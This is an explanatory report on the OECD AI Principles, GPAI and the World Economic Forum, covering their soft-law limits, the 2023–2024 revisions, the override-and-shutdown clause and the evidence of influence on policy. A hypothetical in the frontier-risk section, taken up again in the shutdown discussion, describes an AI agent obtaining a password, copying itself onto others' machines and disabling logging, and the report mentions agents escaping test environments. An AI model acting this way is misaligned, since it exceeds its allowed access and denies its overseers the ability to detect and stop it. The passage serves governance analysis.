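# The OECD AI Principles, the Global Partnership on AI and the World Economic Forum: what they achieve and their limits for frontier AI

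## What are the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the World Economic Forum, and what powers do they have?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and the World Economic Forum are bodies through which governments and companies try to coordinate the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The OECD is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries. GPAI is a partnership of governments and AI experts that has been part of the OECD's work on AI since 2024. The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Swiss foundation known for its annual meeting in Davos and funded mostly by companies.

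These bodies' work on AI consists mainly of principles, reports and practical guidance. Their most influential text is the OECD Council's 2019 Recommendation on AI. It contains the OECD AI Principles, which consist of five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations to governments. None of the three bodies can fine a company or stop it from releasing a product.

### Soft law and hard law

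Soft law means rules or commitments that set expectations but that no court or regulator can enforce. Hard law, such as treaties and statutes, has legal consequences for those who break it. The European Union's AI Act is hard law because regulators can fine companies that break it. A voluntary code of conduct is soft law, however strict its wording. A government that disregards soft law may still face criticism from other governments.

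Governments often choose soft law because it is quicker to agree on. No parliament has to ratify it, and officials are more willing to accept a broad statement when nobody can sue them over it. The OECD's AI principles, for example, took about a year. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to set up a group of experts. More than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society joined the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

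### The OECD

The OECD's members include the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Korea, but not China, India or Brazil. The European Union takes part in the OECD's work.

Member countries fund the OECD. Each contributes an equal share of the core budget plus a share proportional to the size of its economy. The OECD's *Member countries' budget contributions* puts the core budget for 2024 at EUR 229.9 million, with another EUR 122.1 million for programmes that only some members join. In 2023, the United States paid 18.3% of the core budget, Japan 8.5%, Germany 7.6% and Iceland 0.6%. Countries can also give money voluntarily for particular pieces of work.

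A Council with a representative from every member country governs the OECD, sets its budget and appoints its Secretary-General for five years. Under Article 6 of the OECD's 1960 founding convention, the Council normally acts by mutual agreement of all members, although a member may abstain. Every government that does not abstain must therefore accept a text, which tends to favour general wording.

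The Council's two main kinds of act are Decisions, which are legally binding on all members except those that abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The Council chose a Recommendation for AI. The notes published with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe a Recommendation as "a political commitment to the principles they contain", with an expectation that governments will do their best to carry it out. Governments outside the OECD can make the same commitment, and the OECD now counts 47 governments, members and non-members, as adherents.

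A binding Decision would have changed less than one might think, because the OECD cannot impose sanctions. *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a policy brief from the Brazilian research institute Instituto Talanoa, points out that the OECD has no hard enforcement mechanism for any of its instruments, binding or not. It relies on peer pressure instead. Governments compare their performance, publish information and risk looking bad next to other countries. The brief is about environmental policy, but the lack of sanctions applies across the OECD's work.

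For the Recommendation on AI, that pressure works mainly through reporting. The Council has instructed its Digital Policy Committee to report on how adherents are implementing the text, how widely it has spread and whether it is still relevant. In its first such report, in 2024, the committee concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation but that parts of the text needed updating. Ministers revised the text in May that year. The next report is due within five years of that revision, by May 2029, and further reports are due at least every ten years after that.

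These reports are a fairly light form of supervision. The committee consists of officials from the governments under review, and the Recommendation does not require any individual government to report on itself. The intervals are also long for this technology. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three and a half years after the Council adopted the Recommendation and a year and a half before the first report. The Council can act without waiting for a report, as it did in November 2023, when it changed the definition of an AI system to make clear that the Recommendation covers systems that generate content.

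In the Recommendation, the Council calls on all "AI actors", a term that includes organisations and individuals who deploy or operate AI, to put the principles into practice. But only governments formally adhere to the text, so a company that ignores it breaks no commitment to the OECD, and the OECD has no procedure for calling that company to account.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI in 2020. It now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The member countries are all 38 OECD countries and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore; China is not a member.

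GPAI took its present form in July 2024, when it and the OECD combined their work on AI into a single partnership under the GPAI name. The OECD (2024) announced that the partnership included 44 countries and said it hoped to attract more developing and emerging economies. OECD staff now serve as GPAI's secretariat.

GPAI's Plenary makes most of the decisions. It meets twice a year to endorse policy papers, approve the work programme and admit new members. A Council of ministers and senior figures from business, trade unions and civil society gives general direction, and a smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings. Companies and civil society groups can attend the Plenary and speak, but they have no part in its decisions. Governments take part on an equal footing whether or not they belong to the OECD, as ministers stated in the declaration that GPAI (2024) issued in New Delhi.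 GPAI also has a community of more than 500 experts, with support centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo.

GPAI can impose conditions on governments that want to join. An applicant must:

- adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI;
- show that it takes an active part in promoting responsible AI at home and abroad;
- be able to nominate experts who know the subject;
- pay EUR 20,000 a year.

Existing members then decide by consensus, and the new member must keep meeting the conditions. The entry requirement gives a government a reason to accept the OECD Principles, but they remain non-binding. Even if all 46 countries paid the fee, GPAI would collect less than EUR 1 million a year.

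The partnership also rests on soft law. When the European Union's member states approved the New Delhi declaration and the merger plan, the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) recorded both as "non-binding instruments". A member can stop sending experts to GPAI, and no other member can take it to court for doing so.

### The World Economic Forum

The Forum is a private foundation based near Geneva. Klaus Schwab, a German economist, founded it in 1971. Ministers and heads of government attend its meetings, but no treaty created it, so it is not multilateral in the strict sense of a body that states establish and run together.

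The World Economic Forum's *Our Institutional Framework* says that the Swiss authorities gave the foundation the status of "an international organization for public-private cooperation" in 2015. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement signed with the WEF* (2015) uses more modest wording, describing the Forum as an "other international body" and confirming its status as a foundation. This is a catch-all category. Article 14 of Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007) says the government may exceptionally grant privileges to bodies that are not intergovernmental organisations but work closely with them or with states. The department gave easier staff recruitment as an example of what the agreement provides. The status helps the Forum operate in Switzerland but gives it no authority over any other country or any company.

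Companies supply most of the Forum's money. According to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025*, it took in CHF 468.5 million in the year to June 2025, including CHF 286.7 million (about 61%) from partnership and membership payments and CHF 39.6 million from fees for taking part in events. The Forum's total income was larger than the OECD's combined budget for 2024. A year later the Forum had a record 973 partners, according to its *Stakeholder metrics and disclosures*.

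According to the World Economic Forum's *Our leadership and governance*, a Managing Board runs the Forum from day to day and reports to a Board of Trustees. The trustees' co-chairs are Larry Fink, who heads the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chair of the drug company Roche. The Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) also lists as trustees the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, the president of Singapore and several more chief executives. One trustee, Zhu Min, comes from a Chinese policy institute, and the Forum has an office in Beijing. These ties give it direct contact with China, which belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI.

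On AI, the Forum works largely through what it now calls the AI Global Alliance, which has members from more than 500 companies, governments, universities and other organisations. The Alliance publishes frameworks and playbooks, which its members are free to disregard. The World Economic Forum's *Our institutional framework* (2026) states that the Forum's role is "to facilitate shared understanding", and its influence comes from the people and organisations it can bring together.

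### Present-day harms and frontier risks

The OECD's definition of an AI system covers both a program that sorts job applications and the largest existing models. The two pose very different dangers, so a rule that works for one may do little about the other.

An employer might train software on its past recruitment decisions and use it to rank new applicants. If the employer mostly hired men before, the software may learn to score women lower. This is a present-day harm and a serious one for the people who lose out, but existing institutions can address it. Discrimination law already covers it in many countries, applicants can complain, auditors can compare the scores of men and women, and the employer can withdraw the tool once someone finds the fault.

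Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those that developers are about to build. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. Frontier risks are the severe harms that these systems could cause or enable, such as loss of human control, large cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons.

An example is an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision, acting outside its operators' control. Suppose a developer tells an agent to improve a piece of software, and the agent can finish faster with more computing power. It obtains a password, starts copies of itself on somebody else's machines, and turns off the logging that the developer's staff would have used to detect this. The harm can begin on the developer's premises, before any customer has used the system. It may spread in hours,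 and withdrawing the product afterwards may not undo it. Outsiders would have little chance of preventing it unless they knew beforehand what the system could do and how the developer was guarding it, and the developer holds most of that information.

This difference matters for soft law because existing laws, courts and complaints can support a voluntary principle when it applies to the hiring tool. There may be much less support when it applies to the agent, and more depends on whether the developer keeps its promises.

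### Timeline

- 2016: G7 ministers discuss common principles for AI at a meeting in Takamatsu, Japan.
- May 2019: The OECD Council adopts the Recommendation that contains the AI Principles.
- 2020: Fourteen countries and the European Union launch GPAI.
- 2023: The G7, under Japan's presidency, starts the Hiroshima AI Process, which leads to a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI.
- June 2023: The Forum launches its alliance on AI, as the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* records.
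- July 2024: GPAI and the OECD merge their work on AI.
- February 2025: The OECD opens a public questionnaire on how organisations follow the Hiroshima code, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.
- May 2026: The OECD (2026) launches a second, shorter version, aimed particularly at smaller companies.

After a decade of such activity, it is still unclear what governments and companies did differently because of these bodies. It is also unclear whether those changes would make any difference to the most capable systems, where a developer may have only one chance to get its precautions right.

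## What do the OECD AI Principles say, and how have they been revised?

The OECD AI Principles consist of five principles and five recommendations and fill about three pages. Every provision uses "should", and the words "must" and "shall" do not appear. This remained true after the revisions of November 2023 and May 2024.

### Drafting and adoption

According to the OECD, the expert group that prepared the Principles met twice in Paris in the autumn of 2018, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and at a government summit in Dubai in February. Representatives of 20 governments took part, according to *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) from the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard University research institute that had two staff members in the group.

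The experts worked out a common understanding of what an AI system is and what stages it goes through, which the OECD published as a separate paper. Officials on the OECD's digital policy committee then used the experts' proposals to draft the Recommendation, so the governments that would have to adhere to it had the final say on its wording.

All 36 countries that were then OECD members, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, adopted the Principles in May 2019, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later, at their summit in Osaka, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text. China has not adhered to the OECD Recommendation, but it is a G20 member, so the language gained some standing there.

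### The five principles for AI actors

The OECD Council recommends that adherents promote and implement the five principles, and calls on all AI actors to do so "according to their respective roles". In their current form, they are as follows:

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: all stakeholders, meaning everyone involved in AI or affected by it, should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality and a healthier natural environment.
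- 1.2, the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: AI actors should respect these values throughout a system's life and put safeguards in place, such as the capacity for human oversight.
- 1.3, transparency and explainability: AI actors should tell people what a system can and cannot do and when they are dealing with one. People whom its output harms should get enough information to challenge it.
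- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" safety or security risks.
- 1.5, accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every phase.

Most of these come with qualifiers. AI actors should provide information "appropriate to the context", adopt safeguards "consistent with the state of the art" and accept accountability "based on their roles". The qualifiers are reasonable because the same text covers both a shop with a chatbot and a company training the largest models, and a fixed standard would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But the Recommendation does not appoint anyone to judge what is appropriate, so in practice each organisation judges for itself unless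 a law applies.

The reference to the state of the art raises the standard as methods improve, which is useful where good methods exist. But at the frontier, nobody yet knows how to do some things reliably, such as explaining why a very large model gave a particular answer. In these cases, a developer can meet the standard by doing no better than its competitors.

An employer that uses software to rank job applicants can work out roughly what the Principles mean for it. It should tell applicants about the software, check whether the software scores women lower and give rejected applicants a way to object. The Principles give far less guidance to a developer deciding whether its next model poses an "unreasonable" risk of helping someone attack a power grid, because they contain no threshold, test or example for such a case.

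### The five recommendations to governments

| Recommendation | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| 2.1 Research and development | Consider long-term public investment and encourage private investment in trustworthy AI, including open-source tools and open datasets |
| 2.2 An inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem | Foster access to data, computing power and connections, and consider ways to share data safely |
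| 2.3 An enabling, interoperable governance and policy environment | Help AI move from research into use, consider controlled testing environments, and review and adapt regulation "as appropriate" |
| 2.4 Human capacity and the labour market | Give people the skills to use AI, and support workers whom it displaces |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Work together in the OECD and elsewhere, promote global technical standards and develop comparable indicators |

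The wording is softest on public spending and new law. Governments should "consider" public investment, and the stated purpose of reviewing their regulations is to encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". The wording on workers is firmer, since governments "should take steps" to ensure a fair transition.

None of the five recommendations involves licensing or inspecting developers, or testing models before release. A government with no AI legislation could follow all five. The Council also asks governments to pay special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises. This makes sense for spreading AI through an economy but has little to do with the few large companies that build frontier models.

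### The definition of an AI system

The OECD explained at the time that the Council changed the definition ahead of the 2024 report because member countries wanted it to match rules under discussion in the European Union and Japan. Legislators and treaty negotiators have since adopted the new wording, so it has more legal weight than anything else in the Recommendation.

| Element | 2019 wording | 2023 wording |
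|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | "a machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input | not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
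| Variation | "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The change to the objectives matters most for frontier AI. Programmers give some systems an explicit goal, but a large language model acquires its goals in training, partly by imitating human-written text and partly from people's ratings of its answers. Under the 2019 wording, someone could have argued that a model pursuing a goal nobody had given it had no "human-defined" objective and so fell outside the definition. The 2023 wording removes that argument. This is important because fears about losing control of AI are largely about systems with goals that nobody intended.

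The phrase about input describes how a system produces its results. An object-recognition program, for example, takes the pixels of a picture, passes them through a trained network and outputs a label. The input can include rules as well as data, and can come from people or machines.

The revised definition adds "content" to the list of outputs, but the OECD regards content as technically a type of prediction, recommendation or decision, so in its view the old definition already covered ChatGPT. The revision also replaces "real" with "physical", because contrasting "real" with "virtual" environments implied that virtual ones are not real, although an AI system can act in them and receive signals back.

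The last change deals with systems that keep changing after release, such as a voice recognition program that adjusts to its user. It also makes clear that some systems are more autonomous than others, which is what the drafters meant in 2019, although their sentence could be read to mean that a single system's autonomy goes up and down.

Neither version of the definition mentions how capable, expensive or dangerous a system is. The definition separates AI from other software, so singling out frontier AI requires a further test. It has proved broad enough for newer technology, though. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) maps the features people commonly attribute to AI agents onto the elements of the 2023 definition.

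### The May 2024 revision

The broader revision grew out of the 2024 report. In December 2023 the OECD sent adherents a questionnaire that included questions about advanced AI. In its report to the Council, the OECD (2024) presented answers from only 17 respondents on the main opportunities and seven on the main risks. Cyberattacks and disinformation were the leading concerns. One government said more work might be needed to establish whether the Principles were effective against risks from frontier systems, and others wanted regulation alongside them. The OECD nonetheless judged the text fit for purpose overall.

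The 2019 text already stated that systems should function safely under "foreseeable use or misuse". Ministers went further in principle 1.2, under which AI actors should now have safeguards against deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. The report's reasoning was that people can use adaptable systems for tasks their designers never planned, including cyberattacks. This provision is the most relevant to the fear that a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon, but it lets the organisation concerned choose its safeguards and decide whether they are good enough.

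Generative AI also prompted two additions on false information. Respect for human rights and democratic values now includes dealing with misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies. Under principle 1.4, there should now be mechanisms, "where technically feasible", to strengthen information integrity. The report linked information integrity to people's ability to find accurate information from a range of sources. Both additions include a reminder to respect freedom of expression.

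The revision also introduced "responsible business conduct", by which the OECD means that companies should look for and address harm connected to their business, including in their supply chains. AI actors should co-operate "as appropriate" with suppliers, users and others. The report gave hardware providers and investors as examples, and both could matter for frontier AI because developers depend on them for chips and money. The OECD later issued more detailed guidance on finding and addressing such harm. OECD Watch, a civil society network, complained in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance left out many human and environmental risks, but still found it useful.

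The provisions on risk management and traceability moved from the safety principle to the accountability principle because, according to the report, both apply to every principle and every phase of a system's life, not only to safety. AI actors should still apply a "systematic risk management approach" to each phase, so the core duty hardly changed. The list of risks, which already covered bias, privacy, security and safety, now also includes labour rights and intellectual property. The list is open-ended, so it does not exclude loss of control or help with weapons, but it mentions neither.

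The move changed how people classify rules more than it changed what companies have to do. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compared the Principles with 74 types of requirement found in AI rules around the world. After the revision, the share of requirements they matched to accountability rose to 32% and the share they matched to robustness, security and safety fell, although no government had changed its law in the meantime.

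The revision weakened the text in one respect. Under the 2019 text, AI actors should give people harmed by a system plain information about the factors and logic behind its output, so that they can challenge it. In the revised text, plain explanations are meant to help people understand the output, and are expected only "where feasible and useful". People harmed by a system should still get information that enables them to challenge the output, but that information no longer has to be plain or easy to understand. Giardini and Fritz describe the change as a move from understanding to challenging, but the official texts show otherwise.

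The remaining, smaller changes included a mention of environmental sustainability and a call for governments to make their different AI rules work together. Ministers also replaced the definition of the AI lifecycle with a simpler list of phases, which now lists retiring a system separately.

### The clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems

One addition relates directly to frontier risks. Paragraph 51 of the OECD report notes that participants at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 discussed the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", and that further summits in Korea and France would take up the subject. The report therefore suggested that the safety principle could mention the need for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour.

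Ministers accepted the idea six months after the summit, which is very fast for an international text. It became clause 1.4(b) of the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the clause, there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission any AI system that behaves in an undesired way or might cause "undue harm".

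The adopted wording is close to the proposal but adds "safely", which strengthens the clause because switching off a system that a hospital or an electricity network relies on could itself hurt people. It also adds "as appropriate", which weakens the clause because an organisation can now argue that its own system does not need such a mechanism. Neither the clause nor the background notes published with it mention loss of control, the original reason for the proposal, so a reader who has not seen the 2024 report could take the clause for a provision about faulty products.

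It is also unclear who should act. In 2019 the safety principle included duties for "AI actors" to keep records and manage risks, but ministers later moved those duties to the accountability principle. Principle 1.4 now covers systems and mechanisms, with no mention of who should provide them. Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for respecting all the principles according to their roles. But if one company runs another's agent on computers rented from a third, the text does not settle which of them should be able to stop it.

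The OECD's summaries are firmer than the clause. In its press release, the OECD (2024) referred to "robust mechanisms and safeguards", but the word "robust" is not in the clause. According to the background notes to the Recommendation, the override should happen "by human interaction", which would rule out leaving it entirely to another AI system. That phrase is not in the clause either, and governments adhere to the Recommendation, not to the notes.

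The clause would change very little for most developers. A company that offers a model over the internet can already block users, go back to an earlier version or take the model offline, so it could reasonably say that it already has the mechanisms. The clause covers only the ability to intervene, and does not specify how much harm is "undue", how quickly an operator should act, or whether anyone should check beforehand that the shutdown works.

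A stricter reading would require much more. In the earlier example of an agent that copies itself onto other machines and turns off the logs, switching off the original would not stop the copies. To be sure of regaining control, the developer would have needed to limit the agent's access to passwords and outside computers, keep logs the agent could not alter, and rehearse a shutdown with a system that might resist, both during development and after release. The clause can apply during development because the lifecycle definition includes building and testing, but the clause does not oblige a developer to choose the stricter reading.

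Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer cannot recall every copy or force anyone to install a repair. Read strictly, the clause would therefore count against publishing the weights of any model that might prove dangerous. But the same revision added a recommendation that governments consider investing in open-source tools, and because the clause applies only "as appropriate", a developer can publish weights without openly departing from the text.

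The OECD did not present the revision as a response to loss of control. *Evolving with innovation*, its article about the update, describes the Principles as dealing with tangible risks such as cyberattacks, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD studies separately. The clause still has some value as an agreed statement that people should be able to stop an AI system. A legislator who wants a real shutdown requirement can point out that the government has already accepted the idea, but would have to write nearly all of the requirement.

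### Developments since May 2024

The Principles have not changed since the May 2024 revision. In late November 2026 the OECD still listed that revision as the latest update, and the number of adherents was the same as on the day it was made. There is no public sign that governments have begun another revision.

The subject of clause 1.4(b) has become more pressing. Incidents in which AI agents escaped from developers' test environments prompted the OECD to publish *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* in December 2026. Governments could respond by amending the clause to specify who must carry it out and to include a test of whether shutdown works.

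## Have the OECD Principles changed what governments do?

The OECD Principles have clearly influenced the terms governments use when they write about AI. There is weaker evidence that they changed the content of national policies, and very little that they changed what officials or companies do. Any of these changes can happen without the others. A government might copy the OECD's definition of an AI system into a law, which changes its vocabulary, or promise in a national strategy that hiring software will be transparent, which changes its policy. Neither step by itself changes conduct, which would require, for example, inspectors to start checking hiring software or employers to stop using it.

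### Shared vocabulary

The European Union adopted the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system in its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in its convention on AI and human rights. The OECD cited both adoptions in its 2024 report on implementation, and the wording of the texts supports the claim. All three describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and they give the same examples of outputs.

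The convention's definition follows the OECD's almost word for word, but the AI Act's differs in one respect. The OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. EU legislators moved both features into the main definition, which describes a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) treats inference and autonomy as the features that separate AI from traditional software with predetermined outputs. A company could therefore argue that a program with no autonomy falls outside the Act, though the OECD's wording supports that argument less directly.

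The OECD and the EU influenced each other. The OECD had revised its wording partly to match the EU's draft rules. More than half of OECD members belong to the EU, which meant that many governments were working on both texts at once.

A definition settles which products a law covers, but not what their makers must do. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and lighter ones for others. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The OECD Principles contain no such ranking by risk. The convention has had less effect so far. It opened for signature in September 2024, and by March 2026 none of its signatories had ratified it.

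Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, provide the best independent evidence of how far the OECD's vocabulary has spread. They reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, screened 896 academic papers, and found that most definitions used by regulators and standards bodies derived from the OECD's work.

They also found that the OECD's ambiguities had spread with its wording, especially about the difference between an AI system and an AI model. On their account, a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system adds the other components people need to use it, such as an interface. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models and related terms, and many of those 43 simply described a model as part of a system.

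The difference between a model and the systems built on it can decide what a regulator's order achieves. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model. For frontier AI, the model is often what matters most, because a dangerous ability acquired in training can reappear in every product built on it. The AI Act's rules for the most powerful models depend on what counts as a model, which the OECD's definition does not settle.

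The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, published in 2022, spread in a similar way. It helps officials judge a system in its context, since a translation program poses different risks from one that detects diseases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on it for its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The borrowing again went both ways. When the OECD proposed a simpler description of the AI lifecycle in 2024, it noted that NIST already used one.

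### Policy content

In June 2019 the G20 adopted its own version of the Principles, which extended their reach beyond the OECD's members. The G20 includes China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had adhered to the OECD Recommendation at the time. G20 leaders adopt their declarations by consensus, so China's government accepted the text. But the G20 principles are also non-binding, and their general wording did not commit China to any particular policy.

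The OECD's main evidence on policy content comes from its database of national AI policies. By early 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were developing one. The database then held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them reported by adherents and the EU. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) reports that 95 countries had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025, up from 68 three years earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that more than half of newly adopted strategies now come from developing countries.

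The number of initiatives is a poor measure of the Principles' influence, because an initiative can be almost anything a government does about AI. The OECD linked more than 300 of them to the principle on inclusive growth and well-being, including a French programme that helps smaller companies use AI and Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing. A government could easily have started either of these without the Principles.

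Direct acknowledgements from governments are better evidence. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies incorporate or draw on the Principles. Japan referred to them when preparing draft AI guidelines for business, and Denmark and Ireland included them in guidance for the public sector. Governments may overstate the OECD's influence when reporting to it, but these statements identify documents that someone could check. Stanford HAI records that Japan, South Korea and Italy have since passed national AI laws. Researchers could examine those laws for OECD influence on binding duties, although the acknowledgements concern earlier strategies and guidelines.

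*Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) sorted the requirements in 11 AI rulebooks, from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States, under the five principles. Over 40% of the requirements in the EU's AI Act and over 30% of those in the American rulebooks concerned accountability, while over 30% of China's concerned fairness. About 20% of requirements across the jurisdictions concerned safety.

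Governments also pursued the same principle in different ways. To make AI more transparent, some gave people a right to information, others required public disclosure, and others required watermarks on AI-generated content. The study shows that the Principles are a convenient way to sort AI rules, but not that they led governments to adopt them. The researchers did the sorting themselves, and headings as broad as "fairness" and "accountability" would fit most rules about most technologies.

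Faveri and Bhasin looked at national strategies instead, and recorded which goals, methods and principles appeared in 74 of them.

| Element | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

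Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation or focused on legislation and regulation. Governments have thus agreed most readily on ethical language and on spending they already had economic reasons to favour. The figures cover only strategies available in English, and they show whether a strategy mentions a subject, not how seriously the government takes it. They still closely match the OECD's recommendations to governments, which also stress research and skills and require no new regulation.

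### The attribution problem

Even when a national policy closely matches the Principles, they may not have caused it. The government might have written the same policy anyway, because it faced the same problems, followed another country's example or already held the views that the OECD wrote down.

Some policies are too old to be effects of the Principles. Canada, China and Finland published national strategies in 2017, two years before the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation. The OECD's examples of progress on transparency include a 2016 French law on algorithms used by government and Norway's Public Administration Act of 1967. These laws show that some adherents met parts of the Principles before adopting them.

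Governments also helped write the Principles, and their officials probably favoured ideas that their ministries already accepted. Later national policies could therefore resemble the Principles because both reflect a consensus that existed before 2019.

Countries that never adhered to the Principles have done much the same as those that did. Even if all 47 current adherents had a national AI strategy, about half of the 95 countries that Faveri and Bhasin counted as having one would be non-adherents. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) compares an AI bill from Nigeria, a non-adherent, with the OECD Principles. The bill covers human rights, transparency, fairness, safety and accountability but has no provisions on sustainability or inclusive growth. Nigerian legislators may have borrowed partly from the OECD, borrowed from the EU or reached similar conclusions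 on their own.

The EU is the strongest rival explanation in Europe. In 2019, the year of the OECD Recommendation, it asked each member state to draft an AI policy. *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (af Malmborg and Trondal, 2023), which drew on documents and interviews with people involved in Nordic AI policy, found that the EU had used its framing of AI to set the agenda for a coordinated European policy. When a European country's strategy resembles the Principles, the EU may therefore be part of the reason.

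Broader research on how AI policy spreads gives little support to the idea that international organisations strongly influence it. *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, by Singh, Dua and Shehu, compared the AI plans of 53 countries with documents from the EU and six United Nations or associated organisations. It used topic modelling, in which a computer identifies groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. If countries had taken their plans largely from the United Nations, the two sets of documents should have shared topics, but mostly they did not. The exceptions were the EU, whose topic appeared in the plans of most of its members, and the World Bank, which shared a topic with several developing countries.

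This finding is only indirect evidence about the OECD, because the sample did not include OECD documents. The method could also miss the kind of influence the OECD is most likely to have. A government could adopt all five principles in a few paragraphs of a long strategy that is otherwise about farming or start-ups, and the strategy's main topics would hardly change.

Proving that the Principles influenced a policy requires evidence of how officials developed it. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) describes what would count as evidence for the public lists that some governments keep of their own AI systems: copied templates, technical assistance, shared professional networks, or records of why officials chose a particular design. The definition in the AI Act comes close to this standard because its wording matches the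 OECD's and its history is known. For most national strategies, nobody has published comparable evidence. Comparing adherents with similar countries that did not adhere, before and after 2019, would also help, but Faveri and Bhasin grouped countries by region and year, not by adherence.

The OECD's monitoring cannot fill the gap, because it relies on governments to report on themselves. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact person in each jurisdiction to fill in a survey on new policies, including their budgets and target groups. That person has much more reason to list a new programme than to report that an old one failed. The OECD's 2024 report concludes that evidence indicates progress on several principles, using nearly identical words for each.

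### What governments found difficult

The governments that answered the OECD's questionnaire for the 2024 report were mostly positive about the Recommendation. They credited it with guiding policy and helping countries align their approaches. They mainly complained that such high-level principles were hard to turn into practical measures. Some also lacked technical knowledge or money.

Under the transparency principle, people affected by an AI system, such as job applicants screened by hiring software, should be able to understand its output. An official turning this into a rule has to decide what an employer must tell a rejected applicant, how soon, and what happens if the employer refuses. The Principles don't cover any of this. Fritz and Giardini argue that international agreement requires this kind of abstraction. But it leaves each government, including those with the fewest specialists,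 to work out the details itself.

Adherents asked for detailed guidance, technical standards, certification, case studies and help with drafting. The OECD has provided some of this. By early 2024 its online catalogue listed over 700 tools for making AI trustworthy, 34 of them specifically for generative AI. In June 2026, seven years after the Council adopted the Principles, the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page featured a new policy toolkit with practical guidance and examples to help governments apply them.

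### The OECD.AI Index

Some adherents had also asked for better monitoring, including benchmarks. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index, a set of scores for comparing how countries implement the Recommendation. It has five components, one for each of the recommendations to governments. Each component has sub-components based on one or more indicators.

The Index has 28 indicators (OECD, 2026). The OECD first makes the data comparable across countries and estimates missing values. It then converts the indicators, which are measured in different units, to a common scale and combines them using weights. A country's score therefore depends partly on those estimates and weights. The OECD updates the Index every year and warns that changes in the data and indicators can make results hard to compare across years.

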